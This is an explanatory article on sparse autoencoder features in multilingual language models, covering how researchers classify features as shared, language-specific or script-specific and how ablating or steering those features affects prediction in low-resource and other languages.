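# Language-specific and shared sparse autoencoder features for low-resource languages

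## What sparse autoencoder features are and why languages may differ in them

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to break that activity into parts a person can interpret, called features. Some features are active on text in many languages and others on text in only one. The amount of training text available differs enormously between languages, so a language with little text may end up with a different mix of features from English or Spanish.

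### From activation vectors to features

A language model reads text in short pieces called tokens. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers for each token, called the activation vector, which later layers use. The individual entries in this list, called neurons, are hard to interpret. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The paper gives superposition as the likely explanation, meaning that a network represents more things than it has neurons by giving each thing its own direction across many neurons. It also notes that different languages can share neurons with little confusion because they seldom occur together.

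A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to recover those directions. It has two steps. In the notation of Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, lightly simplified, the encoder turns an activation vector $\mathbf{x}$ into a strength for each feature $i$:

$$f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \text{ReLU}(\mathbf{w}_i \cdot \mathbf{x} + b_i)$$

ReLU replaces any negative result with zero, so a feature is either off or on with some positive strength. The decoder then rebuilds the vector by adding up the directions $\mathbf{d}_i$ of the active features, each multiplied by its strength, plus a constant:

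$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b} + \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

The full set of $F$ directions is the dictionary, and $F$ is its width. The autoencoder might represent a Greek sentence about a bridge as a sum of one direction for bridges, another for Greek and a few for grammar and punctuation. Training sets the weights and directions, and researchers work out only afterwards what each feature stands for by looking at the text on which it fires.

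Accurate rebuilding alone would not produce readable features, since the network could use thousands of them faintly on every token. The training method therefore has to keep most of them off. Templeton and colleagues do so with a penalty, minimising

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,\|\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\|\mathbf{d}_i\|\,\right]$$

where the first term is the reconstruction error and a larger $\lambda$ forces more features to zero. Two other methods are common in work on languages. TopK keeps only the $k$ strongest features on each token and sets the rest to zero. JumpReLU gives every feature its own learned threshold and zeroes any activation below it. *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) uses both: JumpReLU for Google's Gemma models, and TopK for Qwen and Llama.

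The choice between TopK and JumpReLU affects what a study can find. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues, 2025) uses a TopK dictionary with $k = 32$ for Llama 3.2 1B, a small model from Meta. At most 32 features can therefore be active on any token, in any language. If Thai needed more features per token than English, a JumpReLU dictionary could show this but a TopK dictionary could not, because only JumpReLU lets the number of active features vary from token to token.

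L0 is the average number of features active per token. In the three dictionaries that Templeton and colleagues trained on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, with widths of about 1, 4 and 34 million features, L0 was under 300. The reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. A count of features leaves out whatever the dictionary fails to reconstruct. Width can also overstate how many features are in use, since about 65% of the features in the largest dictionary were dead, meaning that they never fired over a sample of ten million tokens.

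Some studies use a related tool, the transcoder. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe it as reading one layer and reconstructing the output of a later one, whereas an SAE reconstructs the vector it reads. In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature reads from one layer and helps reconstruct the outputs of that layer and every later one.

### Tokens and scripts

Features activate on tokens, so the way a model's tokenizer splits a language affects every count of feature activations. Developers usually build the tokenizer's vocabulary from character strings that are common in a sample of text. As a result, common English words tend to get one token each, while the tokenizer tends to split words from languages that are rare in the sample into several tokens.

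The writing system can add to this. In UTF-8, the usual standard for storing text as bytes, a plain Latin letter takes one byte, an Arabic or Cyrillic letter two, and a Devanagari or Tamil letter three. Many tokenizers split a character into single bytes when it is missing from their vocabulary. In the model that Bricken and colleagues studied, the Arabic letter ث is split into two tokens, neither of which is a letter. They note that such splitting is common for characters outside the Latin script.

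A language's token fragmentation is the number of tokens its text is split into, relative to the text's length. Fragmentation can distort measurements, including a standard one called activation probability, which is the fraction of tokens in a language's text on which a feature is active. A feature that fires once per word has an activation probability of 1 in a language with one token per word and 0.25 in a language with four, although it has the same function in both. Fragmentation can also give rise to its own features. Bricken and colleagues found one feature that fires on the last token of a split Arabic character and another that fires on the first.

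### What counts as low-resource

A low-resource language is one with little text in the model's training data. Developers often do not publish a breakdown by language, so researchers use the language's share of the web instead. They usually measure this share in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages from which many training sets derive. *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026), a test of language proficiency, gives the shares below from a March 2026 crawl.

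| Language | Script | Share of pages (%) |
|---|---|---|
| English | Latin | 41.06 |
| German | Latin | 5.98 |
| Korean | Hangul | 0.84 |
| Tamil | Tamil | 0.049 |
| Khmer | Khmer | 0.009 |
| Kinyarwanda | Latin | 0.003 |
| Fijian | Latin | 0.0001 |

English has roughly 400,000 times as many pages as Fijian. This gap affects sparse autoencoders as well as language models. If a sample of ten million tokens followed these page shares, only about ten would be Fijian, and a working Fijian feature could activate so rarely that it is mistaken for a dead one.

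The figures are rough. Common Crawl assigns languages with an automatic detector that recognises 160 of them, and the table uses only the main language of each page. Burkert and colleagues warn that the detector probably undercounts languages in non-Latin scripts such as Khmer. W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* (2026) counts websites rather than pages, and puts English at 49.5%, Serbian at 0.2% and Bengali at 0.1% in mid-August. Mortazavi, Salehi and Veisi point out in *The Annotation Bottleneck in Persian Text NLP* (2026) that neither measure counts tokens. They also object that "low-resource" merges different shortages, since Persian has plenty of raw text but patchy labelled data. Raw text matters most for SAE features, because both the language model's pretraining and the autoencoder's training use it without labels.

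There is no agreed cutoff for calling a language low-resource. *The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages* (2024), a review of 150 papers that use the term, found limited consensus on its meaning. *Cultural Fidelity in Large-Language Models* (2024) sets the cutoff at 0.1% of web content, which only 38 of the world's 7,000 or more languages exceeded at the time. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) applies the same cutoff to Common Crawl shares and adds a middle band from 0.1% to 1%. Hindi and Bengali fall in the middle band, and Tamil, Urdu and Swahili fall below it. However, that paper's appendix also gives the grouping used by MultiJail, a safety benchmark, which lists Bengali as low-resource. Burkert and colleagues place Tamil in the middle of three tiers.

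Readers should therefore check which languages a study covers before accepting a claim about low-resource languages in general. Several studies of SAE features use mid-resource languages such as Hindi or Serbian as stand-ins. Hindi has far more resources than the lowest-resource languages. It is one of the eight languages that Llama 3.2 officially supports, and it accounts for 0.45% of the documents in FineWeb2, a large non-English training collection, according to *Apertus* (2025). The *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (2026) puts all African languages together at less than 0.5% of that collection. A result for Hindi may hold for Kinyarwanda, but it needs to be tested there.

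### A concept, a grammar and a script

A well-known SAE feature in Claude 3 Sonnet fires on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. It is a shared feature, meaning that it fires on text in many languages. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), a reissue of the 2024 paper, reports a test that ran the model on the opening sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages, after removing any English in parentheses. In the printed examples, the feature had the highest average activation of all features in Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Russian, Vietnamese and Greek. This is good evidence that one direction can represent a concept across scripts, but it comes from a single hand-picked feature, and none of the six languages is low-resource.

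A language-specific feature fires mainly on text in a single language, as judged by the rule each study adopts. Andrylie and colleagues list a Russian example, number 74675, that fires on affixes marking verb tense and aspect. A language model wrote this description from examples of text on which the feature fires, so it is a hypothesis. A grammar feature like this tracks a particular part of a sentence's grammar, whereas a language-identity feature fires on much of the text in its language, whatever the content. The two can be hard to separate in practice because nearly every Russian sentence has a verb.

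Script features respond to a writing system, or to patterns of characters and tokens, in any language that uses them. Bricken and colleagues found one for Arabic script that fires on Arabic, Farsi and Urdu. Text in the script made up 0.13% of the model's training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature was active, and 98% of those on which it was strongly active. A researcher who tested the feature on Arabic, English, French and Chinese would see it fire only on Arabic and could easily mistake it for a marker of the Arabic language. Adding Farsi or Urdu would correct the error. How features are classified therefore depends on the languages in the sample as well as the classification rule.

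### Three possible answers for low-resource languages

To compare languages fairly, researchers need texts that differ in language but as little as possible in content. Most use parallel text, the same sentences translated into several languages. The standard collection is FLORES-200, which contains translations of English sentences into 200 languages. *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses it for this reason. If a feature fires on the English version of a sentence but not on the Tamil one, the cause is unlikely to be a difference in topic, though it could be a poor translation.

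One explanation is that low-resource languages get fewer shared concept features. A model trained on only a few uses of the Kinyarwanda word for "bridge" may never have linked it to the direction that the English word activates. On parallel text, the Kinyarwanda and English versions would then share few active features. Researchers often measure this with Jaccard overlap, the number of features active in both versions divided by the number active in either. If each version activates 200 features and 100 of them are the same, the overlap is 100/300, or 0.33. The miss rate, which is how often features tied to a meaning fail to fire when the sentence changes language, should also be high. With more training text, overlap should rise and the miss rate should fall, even among languages with the same script.

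It is also possible that low-resource languages get more language-identity features, because a model may learn to recognise a language well before it can handle the content. Much of its activity on such text would then indicate which language it is. If so, languages with less training text should have more features that fire throughout their text, or those features should make up a larger share of the total activation. Steering, which means adding or strengthening such a feature while the model runs, should push the output towards that language. However, a rare language might instead get hardly any features of its own. SAEs learn by reducing the average reconstruction error, and capturing a direction that appears on one token in a million does almost nothing to reduce it.

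The remaining answer is that many apparent language features only detect a script or token pattern. Their number would then depend on the writing system and how much the tokenizer fragments the text, and the amount of training text would have little effect of its own. Such a feature should stop activating when the same sentence is written in another script, as when Hindi is respelled in Latin letters, and it should activate on unrelated languages that share the original script. A true language-identity feature should still activate after the respelling.

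Comparing Korean with Kinyarwanda can help test whether scarcity of text or a distinct script produces identity features. Korean has its own script and nearly 300 times Kinyarwanda's share of the web, while Kinyarwanda uses Latin letters. Kinyarwanda should have more apparent language features than Korean if scarcity is the cause, and fewer if script is. Tamil and Khmer cannot separate the two explanations, because each has both a small share of the web and its own script.

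The three answers can all be true at once. A language could have few shared features and many script features, and low overlap with English is consistent with either. A low count can also come from the dictionary, because one trained mostly on English text may lack directions that the model uses for Kinyarwanda. Reconstruction error, measured separately for each language, gives some indication of this problem.

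## How a feature is classed as shared, language-specific or script-specific

To classify features, researchers run a model on text in several languages, record each feature's activations, and apply a rule to them. There is no standard rule. Some rules consider how strongly a feature fires, others consider only whether it fires, and nearly all depend on a cutoff the researchers choose. Two studies may therefore classify the same feature differently, one as language-specific and the other as shared, even when they use the same activations.

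### Differences in average strength

The simplest measure compares average activation. *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* takes a feature's mean activation $\mu_A$ over the tokens of language $A$ and subtracts the average of its means in the other languages. With $n$ languages, and in slightly simplified notation, this is

$$\nu_A = \mu_A - \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{k \neq A}\mu_k$$

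The paper calculates $\nu$ from 100 parallel sentences in ten languages: English, Spanish, French, Portuguese, Japanese, Korean, Chinese, Thai, Vietnamese and Arabic. It then ranks all features for each language and treats the top-ranked ones as language-specific.

The method ranks features without a cutoff, so every language gets a top feature, however weak, and the researchers decide how many to keep as language-specific. The ranking is enough for choosing features to ablate, but it cannot show whether Kinyarwanda has more language-specific features than Korean.

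A feature can also rank high for a language without being specific to it. Suppose a feature has a mean activation of 10 in both French and Spanish and 0 in the other eight languages. Its $\nu$ for French is 10 − 10/9, or about 8.9. A feature with a mean of 8 in French and 0 everywhere else has a $\nu$ of 8, so it ranks lower even though it is specific to French. In six layers of Gemma 2 2B, the second-ranked French feature is also among the top two Spanish features.

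### Entropy of activation probabilities

Most other rules ignore strength and start from activation probability. *Language-Specific Neurons* (2024) introduced the best-known one, language activation probability entropy (LAPE), for neurons. It converts a neuron's activation probabilities $p_k$ into shares $q_k$ that add up to 1, then calculates the entropy of those shares, which measures how evenly they spread over the languages:

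$$q_k = \frac{p_k}{\sum_j p_j}, \qquad H = -\sum_k q_k \ln q_k$$

The entropy is 0 if the unit fires in only one language and reaches its maximum, $\ln n$, if it fires equally often in all $n$ languages. A low value therefore indicates a language-specific unit.

A feature might fire on 12% of tokens in language A, 3% in B, 3% in C and 2% in D. Dividing each rate by the 20% total gives shares of 0.60, 0.15, 0.15 and 0.10. The entropy is 0.306 + 0.285 + 0.285 + 0.230 = 1.106. The maximum for four languages is 1.386, so the normalised score is 0.80 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the feature looks broad by entropy alone.

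LAPE also needs cutoffs. As Andrylie and colleagues describe it, the original method excludes neurons whose activation probability is below the 95th percentile of all activation probabilities, then keeps the 1% of neurons with the lowest entropy. That 1% can include a neuron that fires in two languages, which counts as specific to both. *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* (2025), which applies LAPE to models of computer code, warns that the method is "highly dependent on hyperparameter thresholds".

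These cutoffs do not transfer to sparse autoencoders. The 95th percentile was 0.505 for neurons in Llama 2 70B, but Andrylie and colleagues found it to be 0.0007 for SAE features, which are off most of the time. A minimum that low excludes almost nothing. Their version, SAE-LAPE, replaces it with three conditions for a language-specific feature:

- It fires on more than 10% of tokens in at least one language.
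- It fires in at least 98% of the text examples in that language.
- Its activation probability in every other language is below 50% of its highest one.

A feature that meets the first two conditions but reaches 50% in two or more languages counts as shared. The procedure sets no separate cutoff for entropy.

The feature in the example meets the first condition with 12%, and the third because no other language exceeds 3%, which is less than half of 12%. Whether it meets the second depends on how its activations are distributed across texts. The texts in the study average about 40 tokens. If the feature fired independently on each token, 99.4% of texts of that length would contain at least one activation, and the feature would pass. If its activations were concentrated in texts on one topic, it would probably fail. SAE-LAPE can therefore class a feature with a normalised entropy of 0.80 as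 specific to A.

The disagreement can be even larger, because the third condition limits how often a feature fires in each of the other languages but not the total across them. Andrylie and colleagues compare 15 languages. A feature could fire on 12% of tokens in one language and 5.9% in each of the other 14, and still qualify as specific to the first. Only 13% of its firing would be in that language, and its normalised entropy would be 0.99.

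Token fragmentation alone could produce the example's numbers. If the feature fires once on 12% of words in each language, and a word takes one token in A, four in B and C, and six in D, the per-token activation probabilities are 12%, 3%, 3% and 2%. The feature then looks specific to A.

### Shares of firing

A more direct rule sets a threshold on the largest share. Cohere Labs' *Inside Tiny Aya*, a study of a 3.35-billion-parameter model built for more than 70 languages, classes a feature as language-specific if at least 60% of its firing is in one language. A feature is script-specific if at least 50% of its firing is in one writing system, and universal if its entropy across scripts is at least 0.70. The remaining features are mixed. The example feature is exactly at the 60% threshold, so it counts as language-specific. If it fired on 4% of tokens in B instead of 3%, the share for A would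 fall to 57% and the feature would no longer be language-specific. Cohere Labs did not test how other thresholds would change the results.

Raw shares are also inflated for languages with a high activation density. In Tiny Aya, an average Irish token activates about 645 features and an English one about 143, and Irish accounted for 80% of the features classed as language-specific before Cohere Labs corrected for this. The correction in effect divides a feature's firing in each language by that language's density, so that every language has the same total firing. If A in the example activated 600 features per token and the other languages 100 each, the adjusted shares would be 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2, and the feature would no longer be specific to A. LAPE adjusts for the amount of text in each language but not for density. This omission matters less with a TopK dictionary, where density hardly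 varies.

In *LANGSAE EDITING* (2026), Kim, Yoon and colleagues train an SAE on the text embeddings used by a multilingual search system and classify its features with a single threshold. They class a feature as unique to a language if it is active on at least 99.9% of texts in that language and on less than 99.9% in every other. A feature active on 99.9% of French texts and 99.8% of Spanish ones would therefore count as uniquely French. They put features that pass the threshold in several languages in a separate group, and note that these may reflect shared scripts, tokenization or quirks of the corpus.

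### Counting sequences instead of tokens

Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, use normalised entropy as a score with no cutoff. They compare English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese by counting the 16-token sequences in which a feature fires at least once. Counting sequences rather than tokens makes a frequent feature look more widely shared. If the example feature fired independently on each token, it would be active in about 87% of sequences in A, 39% in B and C, and 28% in D, and its normalised entropy would rise from 0.80 to 0.93.

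Harrasse and colleagues calculate the score both on a general sample of 600,000 sequences and on the 100 sequences that activate each feature most strongly. The top-100 score is consistently lower. The main difference is in the earliest layers, where many features respond mainly to one token but also fire on unrelated ones. Using only the top 100 sequences takes activation strength into account, but leaves out most of the cases where a common feature fires.

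The paper's appendix adds a yes-or-no rule that classes a feature as language-specific if it fires on at least 3% of all tokens and at least half of the sequences in which it fires are in one language. With equal amounts of text in each language, the example feature fires on 5% of tokens, but only about 45% of the sequences in which it fires are in A, so it is not language-specific under this rule. The same appendix reports that at least 77% of each non-English language's features also belong to the English set. The rule as written cannot produce overlaps this large, because a feature can qualify for two languages only if its sequences are split exactly evenly between them.

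### How the list of languages changes the verdict

Under all these rules, a feature's class depends on which languages are compared. The table below adds other languages to the comparison while keeping the example feature's behaviour in A to D fixed. It assumes that the feature meets SAE-LAPE's condition on text examples.

| Languages added to A–D | Share in A | 60% rule | Normalised entropy | SAE-LAPE |
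|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | Specific | 0.80 | Specific |
| Four in which it never fires | 0.60 | Specific | 0.53 | Specific |
| Four in which it fires on 2% of tokens | 0.43 | Not specific | 0.86 | Specific |
| One in which it fires on 12% of tokens | 0.38 | Not specific | 0.84 | Shared |

Adding languages in which the feature never fires makes it look more specialised by entropy but does not affect the other measures. Adding several languages in which it occasionally fires changes its class under the 60% rule but not under SAE-LAPE. Comparing feature counts from a study of five languages with counts from a study of 61 is therefore risky.

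The last row resembles the Arabic-script feature that also fires on Farsi and Urdu. If the added language uses the same script as A, 75% of the feature's firing is in that script, and the feature becomes script-specific under Cohere Labs' thresholds. A study can only make this correction if it includes at least two languages per script. Hindi can be compared with Marathi or Nepali, which also use Devanagari, but no other major language uses the Thai script. Cohere Labs describes a Tiny Aya feature that fires on nearly all Thai text as a Thai-script detector, but firing counts on ordinary text cannot show whether it responds to the script or the language.

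In *LangFIR* (2026), Wong, Sajjad and Siddique use random tokens instead of text in comparison languages. They run the model on 100 sentences in the target language and on 100 sequences of tokens picked at random from the tokenizer's vocabulary. They keep the features that fire in every sentence, then discard those that also fire in every random sequence. This typically leaves fewer than five features per language at the layer they study.

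This method is attractive for low-resource languages because it needs little text. However, the rule does not exclude a feature that fires on both German and Dutch. Wong and colleagues check for such overlap afterwards by measuring each language's top feature on English, Portuguese, German, Polish and Chinese, but this would not reveal a feature shared with Dutch. The random sequences may also filter out features for some scripts better than others. They contain many Latin-script tokens, so they should filter out Latin-script features. If a tokenizer has very few Khmer tokens, a feature for Khmer script would probably remain and look like a feature for the Khmer language.

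### What frequency filters and on/off counts leave out

Requiring a feature to fire on more than 10% of tokens removes nearly every feature for a particular concept. Few texts mention the Golden Gate Bridge, so a feature for it would fail in every language. Andrylie and colleagues use this filter because they are looking for features that are common throughout a language. They also apply it to shared features, so a low count of shared features in a language would be weak evidence that the language lacks shared concepts, since the filter has already removed most features for those concepts.

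The filter also casts doubt on some labels. Andrylie and colleagues describe one Korean feature as dedicated to King Sejong and the invention of the Hangul alphabet. But the feature must have fired in at least 98% of the Korean texts to be selected, and most of those texts presumably have nothing to do with King Sejong. The label comes from the examples that activate the feature most strongly, and probably describes only a small part of what the feature responds to.

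Frequency filters may also affect languages unequally. Andrylie and colleagues suggest that English features are more fine-grained because English dominates the training data of both the model and the autoencoder, and that they therefore do not always pass the filter. If ten narrow features each cover a part of English, all ten could fall below the 10% threshold, while a single coarse feature for a less common language passes easily. The less common language would then appear to have more features of its own.

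On/off counts have a different weakness, which is that they ignore how strongly a feature activates. If the example feature had an average strength of 10 when active in A and 60 when active in D, its mean activation over all tokens would be 1.2 in both. The measure $\nu$ would rank it equally for the two languages if its strength in B and C was the same as in A, but every on/off rule would still assign it to A or to no language. SAE-LAPE produced such cases. One feature it classed as Japanese is strongly active on Bulgarian word parts, and one it classed as Turkish also responds to verb endings common in Romance languages.

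Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, defends counting features as either on or off in JumpReLU dictionaries. At a middle layer of Gemma 3 27B, the median active feature fired at 1.67 times its threshold, and only 11.6% of active features were within 10% of theirs. Most activations are therefore more than threshold noise, though their strength may still differ between languages.

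### Overlap between active sets

Jaccard overlap compares texts and does not assign any feature to a language. If $F(s)$ is the active set for sentence $s$ at a given layer, the overlap between two sentences is

$$J(s, s') = \frac{|F(s) \cap F(s')|}{|F(s) \cup F(s')|}$$

The value depends on which tokens contribute to the set. Karne uses only the last token of each sentence. Averaging over all tokens ranked the results in the same order but did not cleanly separate translations from unrelated sentences. *One Language, Two Scripts* (2026), an earlier study of Serbian in its Latin and Cyrillic alphabets, applies the same formula to 30 sentence pairs.

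The feature overlap between two sentences means little without a baseline, because unrelated sentences also share features for punctuation, sentence endings and common grammar. To get a baseline, Karne replaces one of the two sentences with an unrelated one in the same language and script, with a length within three words of the original. The difference between the two overlaps is better evidence of shared content than either overlap alone.

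A difference in set size also limits the overlap. If one sentence activates 100 features and the other 300, the overlap cannot exceed 0.33, even if all 100 are among the 300. In Tiny Aya, Irish averages 645 active features and English 143, and the maximum overlap for sets of those sizes is 0.22. A low overlap between languages with very different numbers of active features may therefore reflect that difference more than a lack of shared features.

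Some studies apply the formula to selected features rather than to all active ones. *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) uses SAE-LAPE to select the features associated with a language separately for its native script and for Latin letters, then compares the two selections. The selection leaves out features that fire broadly across languages. Suppose a Hindi sentence activates 200 features, including ten selected as Hindi features, and respelling it in Latin letters replaces those ten with ten others. The overlap between the selected sets is 0, but the overlap between the full active sets is 190/210, or 0.90. A near-zero result from Verma and colleagues is therefore compatible with a high one from Karne.

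### Firing in both languages and meaning the same in both

A feature can fire in many languages without representing a shared concept. *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) examines features that fire in at least four of six languages just before a model answers a problem. The most consistent ones responded to the full stop or colon before the answer, to words that introduce it, such as "is", "ist" and "es", and to tokens that begin a reasoning step. These features are shared, but they track the layout of an answer rather than the subject of the problem.

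A feature must fire on both a sentence and its translation, and stay off for most unrelated sentences, before parallel text is evidence that it represents a shared meaning. Firing on both versions is not enough, because a feature that is active on 90% of the English sentences and 90% of the Russian ones in a parallel corpus must fire on both versions of at least 80% of the pairs, whatever it represents.

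Karne's test partly controls for surface form. It starts with cases in which a feature fires on both an English sentence and a reworded Russian translation, which differ in language, script and wording. A language model is then used to remove features whose automatic labels describe surface form. The miss rate is the share of the remaining cases in which the feature does not fire on another version of the sentence, such as a Serbian translation.

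The selection does not require a feature to be inactive on unrelated sentences, so very common features can still be selected. Removing the surface-form labels did not detectably change the results.

The miss rate also needs a baseline, because features sometimes fail to fire on a rewording in the same language. Karne used reworded English as the baseline and found that the selected features missed Serbian more often. A feature that fired in English and Russian therefore would not necessarily respond to the same meaning in a third language. A miss also does not prove that the model has lost the meaning, because a related but more general feature may fire instead.

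## Searches for features that fire in only one language

A feature that fires mainly on Korean text may have no effect on how the model handles Korean. To test this, researchers select candidate features, change them while the model runs, and measure how its predictions change in Korean and in other languages. The studies all show that some language-specific features affect the model's predictions. It is less clear how many such features each language has, and whether they determine which language the model writes in.

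### Ablating the highest-ranked features

*Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* ranks features by $\nu$, the gap between a feature's mean activation in one language and its average in the others. It studies Google's Gemma 2 2B and 9B and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. The features come from public sparse autoencoders trained on the residual stream, the running vector to which each layer adds its output. In most of the ten languages, the top feature has a much higher $\nu$ than the second, while a randomly chosen feature's $\nu$ is too small to see on the plot. The later experiments leave out English because it often behaves differently from the other languages.

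To ablate a feature, the paper removes the part of the activation vector that lies along the feature's direction. If $\hat{\mathbf{d}}$ is that direction scaled to length 1, the new vector is

$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} - (\hat{\mathbf{d}} \cdot \mathbf{x})\,\hat{\mathbf{d}}$$

Ablating a language's top two features raises the model's loss (how badly it predicts the next token) much more on text in that language than on other text. The size of the increase varies considerably between layers. The paper plots these increases but does not tabulate them. Ablation also removes contributions from any other features that point partly in the same direction, so it tests the direction more than the individual feature.

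In some layers, ablating the top two French features together raises the loss on French text by more than the two separate increases combined. On Spanish and Japanese text, the joint effect is roughly the sum of the separate ones. The two features may therefore be partly redundant in French, in which case ablating one at a time would understate their importance.

A further experiment tests whether the features only detect particular tokens. GPT-4o wrote five short sentences per language, each ending in a noun, and the researchers replaced the noun with its equivalent in other languages. A French or Korean noun activates the Spanish feature more strongly at the end of a Spanish sentence than on its own, and activates its own language's feature less. A feature that only detected tokens would respond to the noun the same way in both cases. The sample is small, but the result suggests that these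 features also respond to the language of the surrounding text.

The paper then uses the features to control when to steer the model towards continuing a text in a different language. It adds the difference between the model's average activations in the two languages only on tokens where the source language's top two features are active. Applied to three layers, this succeeded more often than ungated steering at one layer in 21 of 27 combinations of language and model. For Thai in Llama 3.1 8B, however, the success rate fell from 88.4% to 78.0%. The features only determine where the difference is added, so the result supports using them to detect languages more than to change the output language.

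Andrylie and colleagues report that Chou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Language Control in Multilingual Transformers via Sparse Feature Steering*, also select features by differences in mean activation and find that steering these features can control the output language, with effects that vary across layers.

### Counts in fifteen languages

Andrylie and colleagues searched all 16 layers of Llama 3.2 1B with SAE-LAPE, their rule based on how often a feature fires. The dictionaries reconstruct the output of each layer's feed-forward network, which processes each token separately. They contain 131,072 features per layer, or about 2.1 million in total. Using 40,000 to 120,000 tokens of text per language, the researchers found 540 features specific to one language and 503 shared by two or more.

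Most language-specific features and most features shared by two to eight languages are in the middle to late layers. Features shared by nine to fifteen languages are mainly in the early to middle layers. Andrylie and colleagues interpret this as support for the view that early layers convert text into a common representation and late layers convert it back into a particular language. They also calculate which output tokens each feature makes more likely. A Korean feature in layer 4 promotes tokens such as "Seoul" and "Samsung" in Latin letters, while one in layer 15 promotes words in Korean script.

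The table below gives the number of features the appendix lists for each of nine languages. Its middle column shows each language's share of the documents in the autoencoder's training sample.

| Language | Share of autoencoder's training documents (%) | Language-specific features |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 7.2 | 5 |
| French | 6.8 | 11 |
| German | 8.3 | 13 |
| Italian | 3.7 | 18 |
| Korean | None listed | 22 |
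| Chinese | None listed | 24 |
| Russian | None listed | 26 |
| Japanese | None listed | 33 |
| Vietnamese | None listed | 37 |

English makes up the remaining 74% of the documents. Andrylie and colleagues report that all five languages in the training sample have fewer language-specific features than the other ten, so English must have fewer than Korean's 22. That leaves at least 330 features for Portuguese, Hindi, Thai, Bulgarian and Turkish, an average of at least 66 each.

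Languages that are less represented in the autoencoder's training text have more language-specific features by this count. The number of features does not follow which languages the language model officially supports. Portuguese, Hindi and Thai are among the eight languages that Llama 3.2 officially supports, and together with Bulgarian and Turkish they average at least twice as many features as Russian or Chinese, which it does not officially support.

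These counts are weak evidence that scarce text produces more identity features. The frequency filter may lower the counts for well-covered languages such as English, and the dictionary may fit unfamiliar languages poorly. The dictionary can use up to 32 features on every Vietnamese token even if its training data contained almost no Vietnamese, and it may have learned some of those features from other text. One of the 37 Vietnamese features also responds strongly to Romanian and Eastern European place names, and another to Cambodian place names.

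The descriptions of these features vary in quality. Andrylie and colleagues gave a language model each description and asked it to predict which texts activate the feature. Its median accuracy was about 75%, compared with 50% for guessing. But with the description of the Korean feature labelled as about King Sejong, the model identified only 4% of the activating texts.

### Effects on prediction and generation

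Andrylie and colleagues suppress a language's features by subtracting a fixed fraction of each feature's maximum activation at every token, in all layers at once. They then measure perplexity, which rises as the model gets worse at predicting text. The table gives results for a fraction of 0.1, the smallest they tried.

| Suppressed features | Normal perplexity in that language | Rise in that language | Largest rise in another language |
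|---|---|---|---|
| Portuguese | 28.3 | 484.0 | 11.0 (Turkish) |
| Korean | 40.3 | 103.1 | 3.7 (Turkish) |
| Italian | 20.6 | 65.2 | 3.7 (Turkish) |
| Hindi | 9.9 | 20.8 | 27.4 (Turkish) |
| Vietnamese | 44.9 | 9.0 | 5.8 (Turkish) |
| German | 24.0 | 2.1 | 2.2 (Turkish) |
| Russian | 20.8 | 1.0 | 2.2 (Korean) |

The Portuguese, Korean and Italian results are strong evidence of a specific effect, because the researchers subtract the same vectors whatever the language of the text. Turkish starts from a much higher perplexity of 61.5, so its rise under Hindi suppression is proportionally smaller than Hindi's own. German and Russian show little sign of a specific effect at this strength.

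The number of language-specific features does not predict the size of the effect of suppressing them. Suppressing 22 Korean features does far more damage than suppressing 26 Russian or 37 Vietnamese ones.

Adding the features has different effects from subtracting them. With the same fraction, adding Portuguese features slightly improves predictions of Portuguese but raises perplexity by 322.5 in Spanish, 140.9 in Italian and only 6.2 in Chinese. Features that seem specific to Portuguese when the model reads text can therefore interfere most with closely related languages when added. Adding or subtracting features shared by all 15 languages has small, fairly even effects.

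The separation between languages is less clear on XWinograd, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to. Suppressing Japanese features in all layers, at a fraction of 0.2, cut English accuracy from 81% to 52%, close to guessing. Suppressing French features left French accuracy unchanged. Suppressing features only in layers 3 to 13 caused small changes. A small rise in perplexity in other languages is therefore not enough to show that an intervention preserves the model's abilities in them.

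Steering the model to write in a chosen language also had mixed results. Andrylie and colleagues added one language's features at different strengths and generated 100 texts per setting without a prompt. Stronger steering produced the target language more often, but also more incoherent text. Many successful outputs were mixtures, such as an English request for Python code that switches to French halfway through. The scoring was lenient, since a single meaningful word part from a language other than English counted as a change.

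### Identifying a language from its features

If identity features respond reliably to a language, counting their activations should identify a text's language. Andrylie and colleagues add up the activations of each language's features across all tokens and layers and choose the language with the highest total. With Llama 3.2 1B, this method performed slightly worse than fastText, a standard language-identification tool, on the 15 languages. A version that used neurons instead of features performed poorly.

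The results were less even across languages for Gemma 2. Overall accuracy was 92.4% for the 2B model and 91.7% for the 9B model, compared with 98.3% for fastText, but the method recognised only 9.8% of English texts with the smaller model and none with the larger. English has the fewest language-specific features in both sets of dictionaries, which puts it at a disadvantage when the method counts activations. These dictionaries also set no fixed limit on how many features can fire on a token, which may make the imbalance worse.

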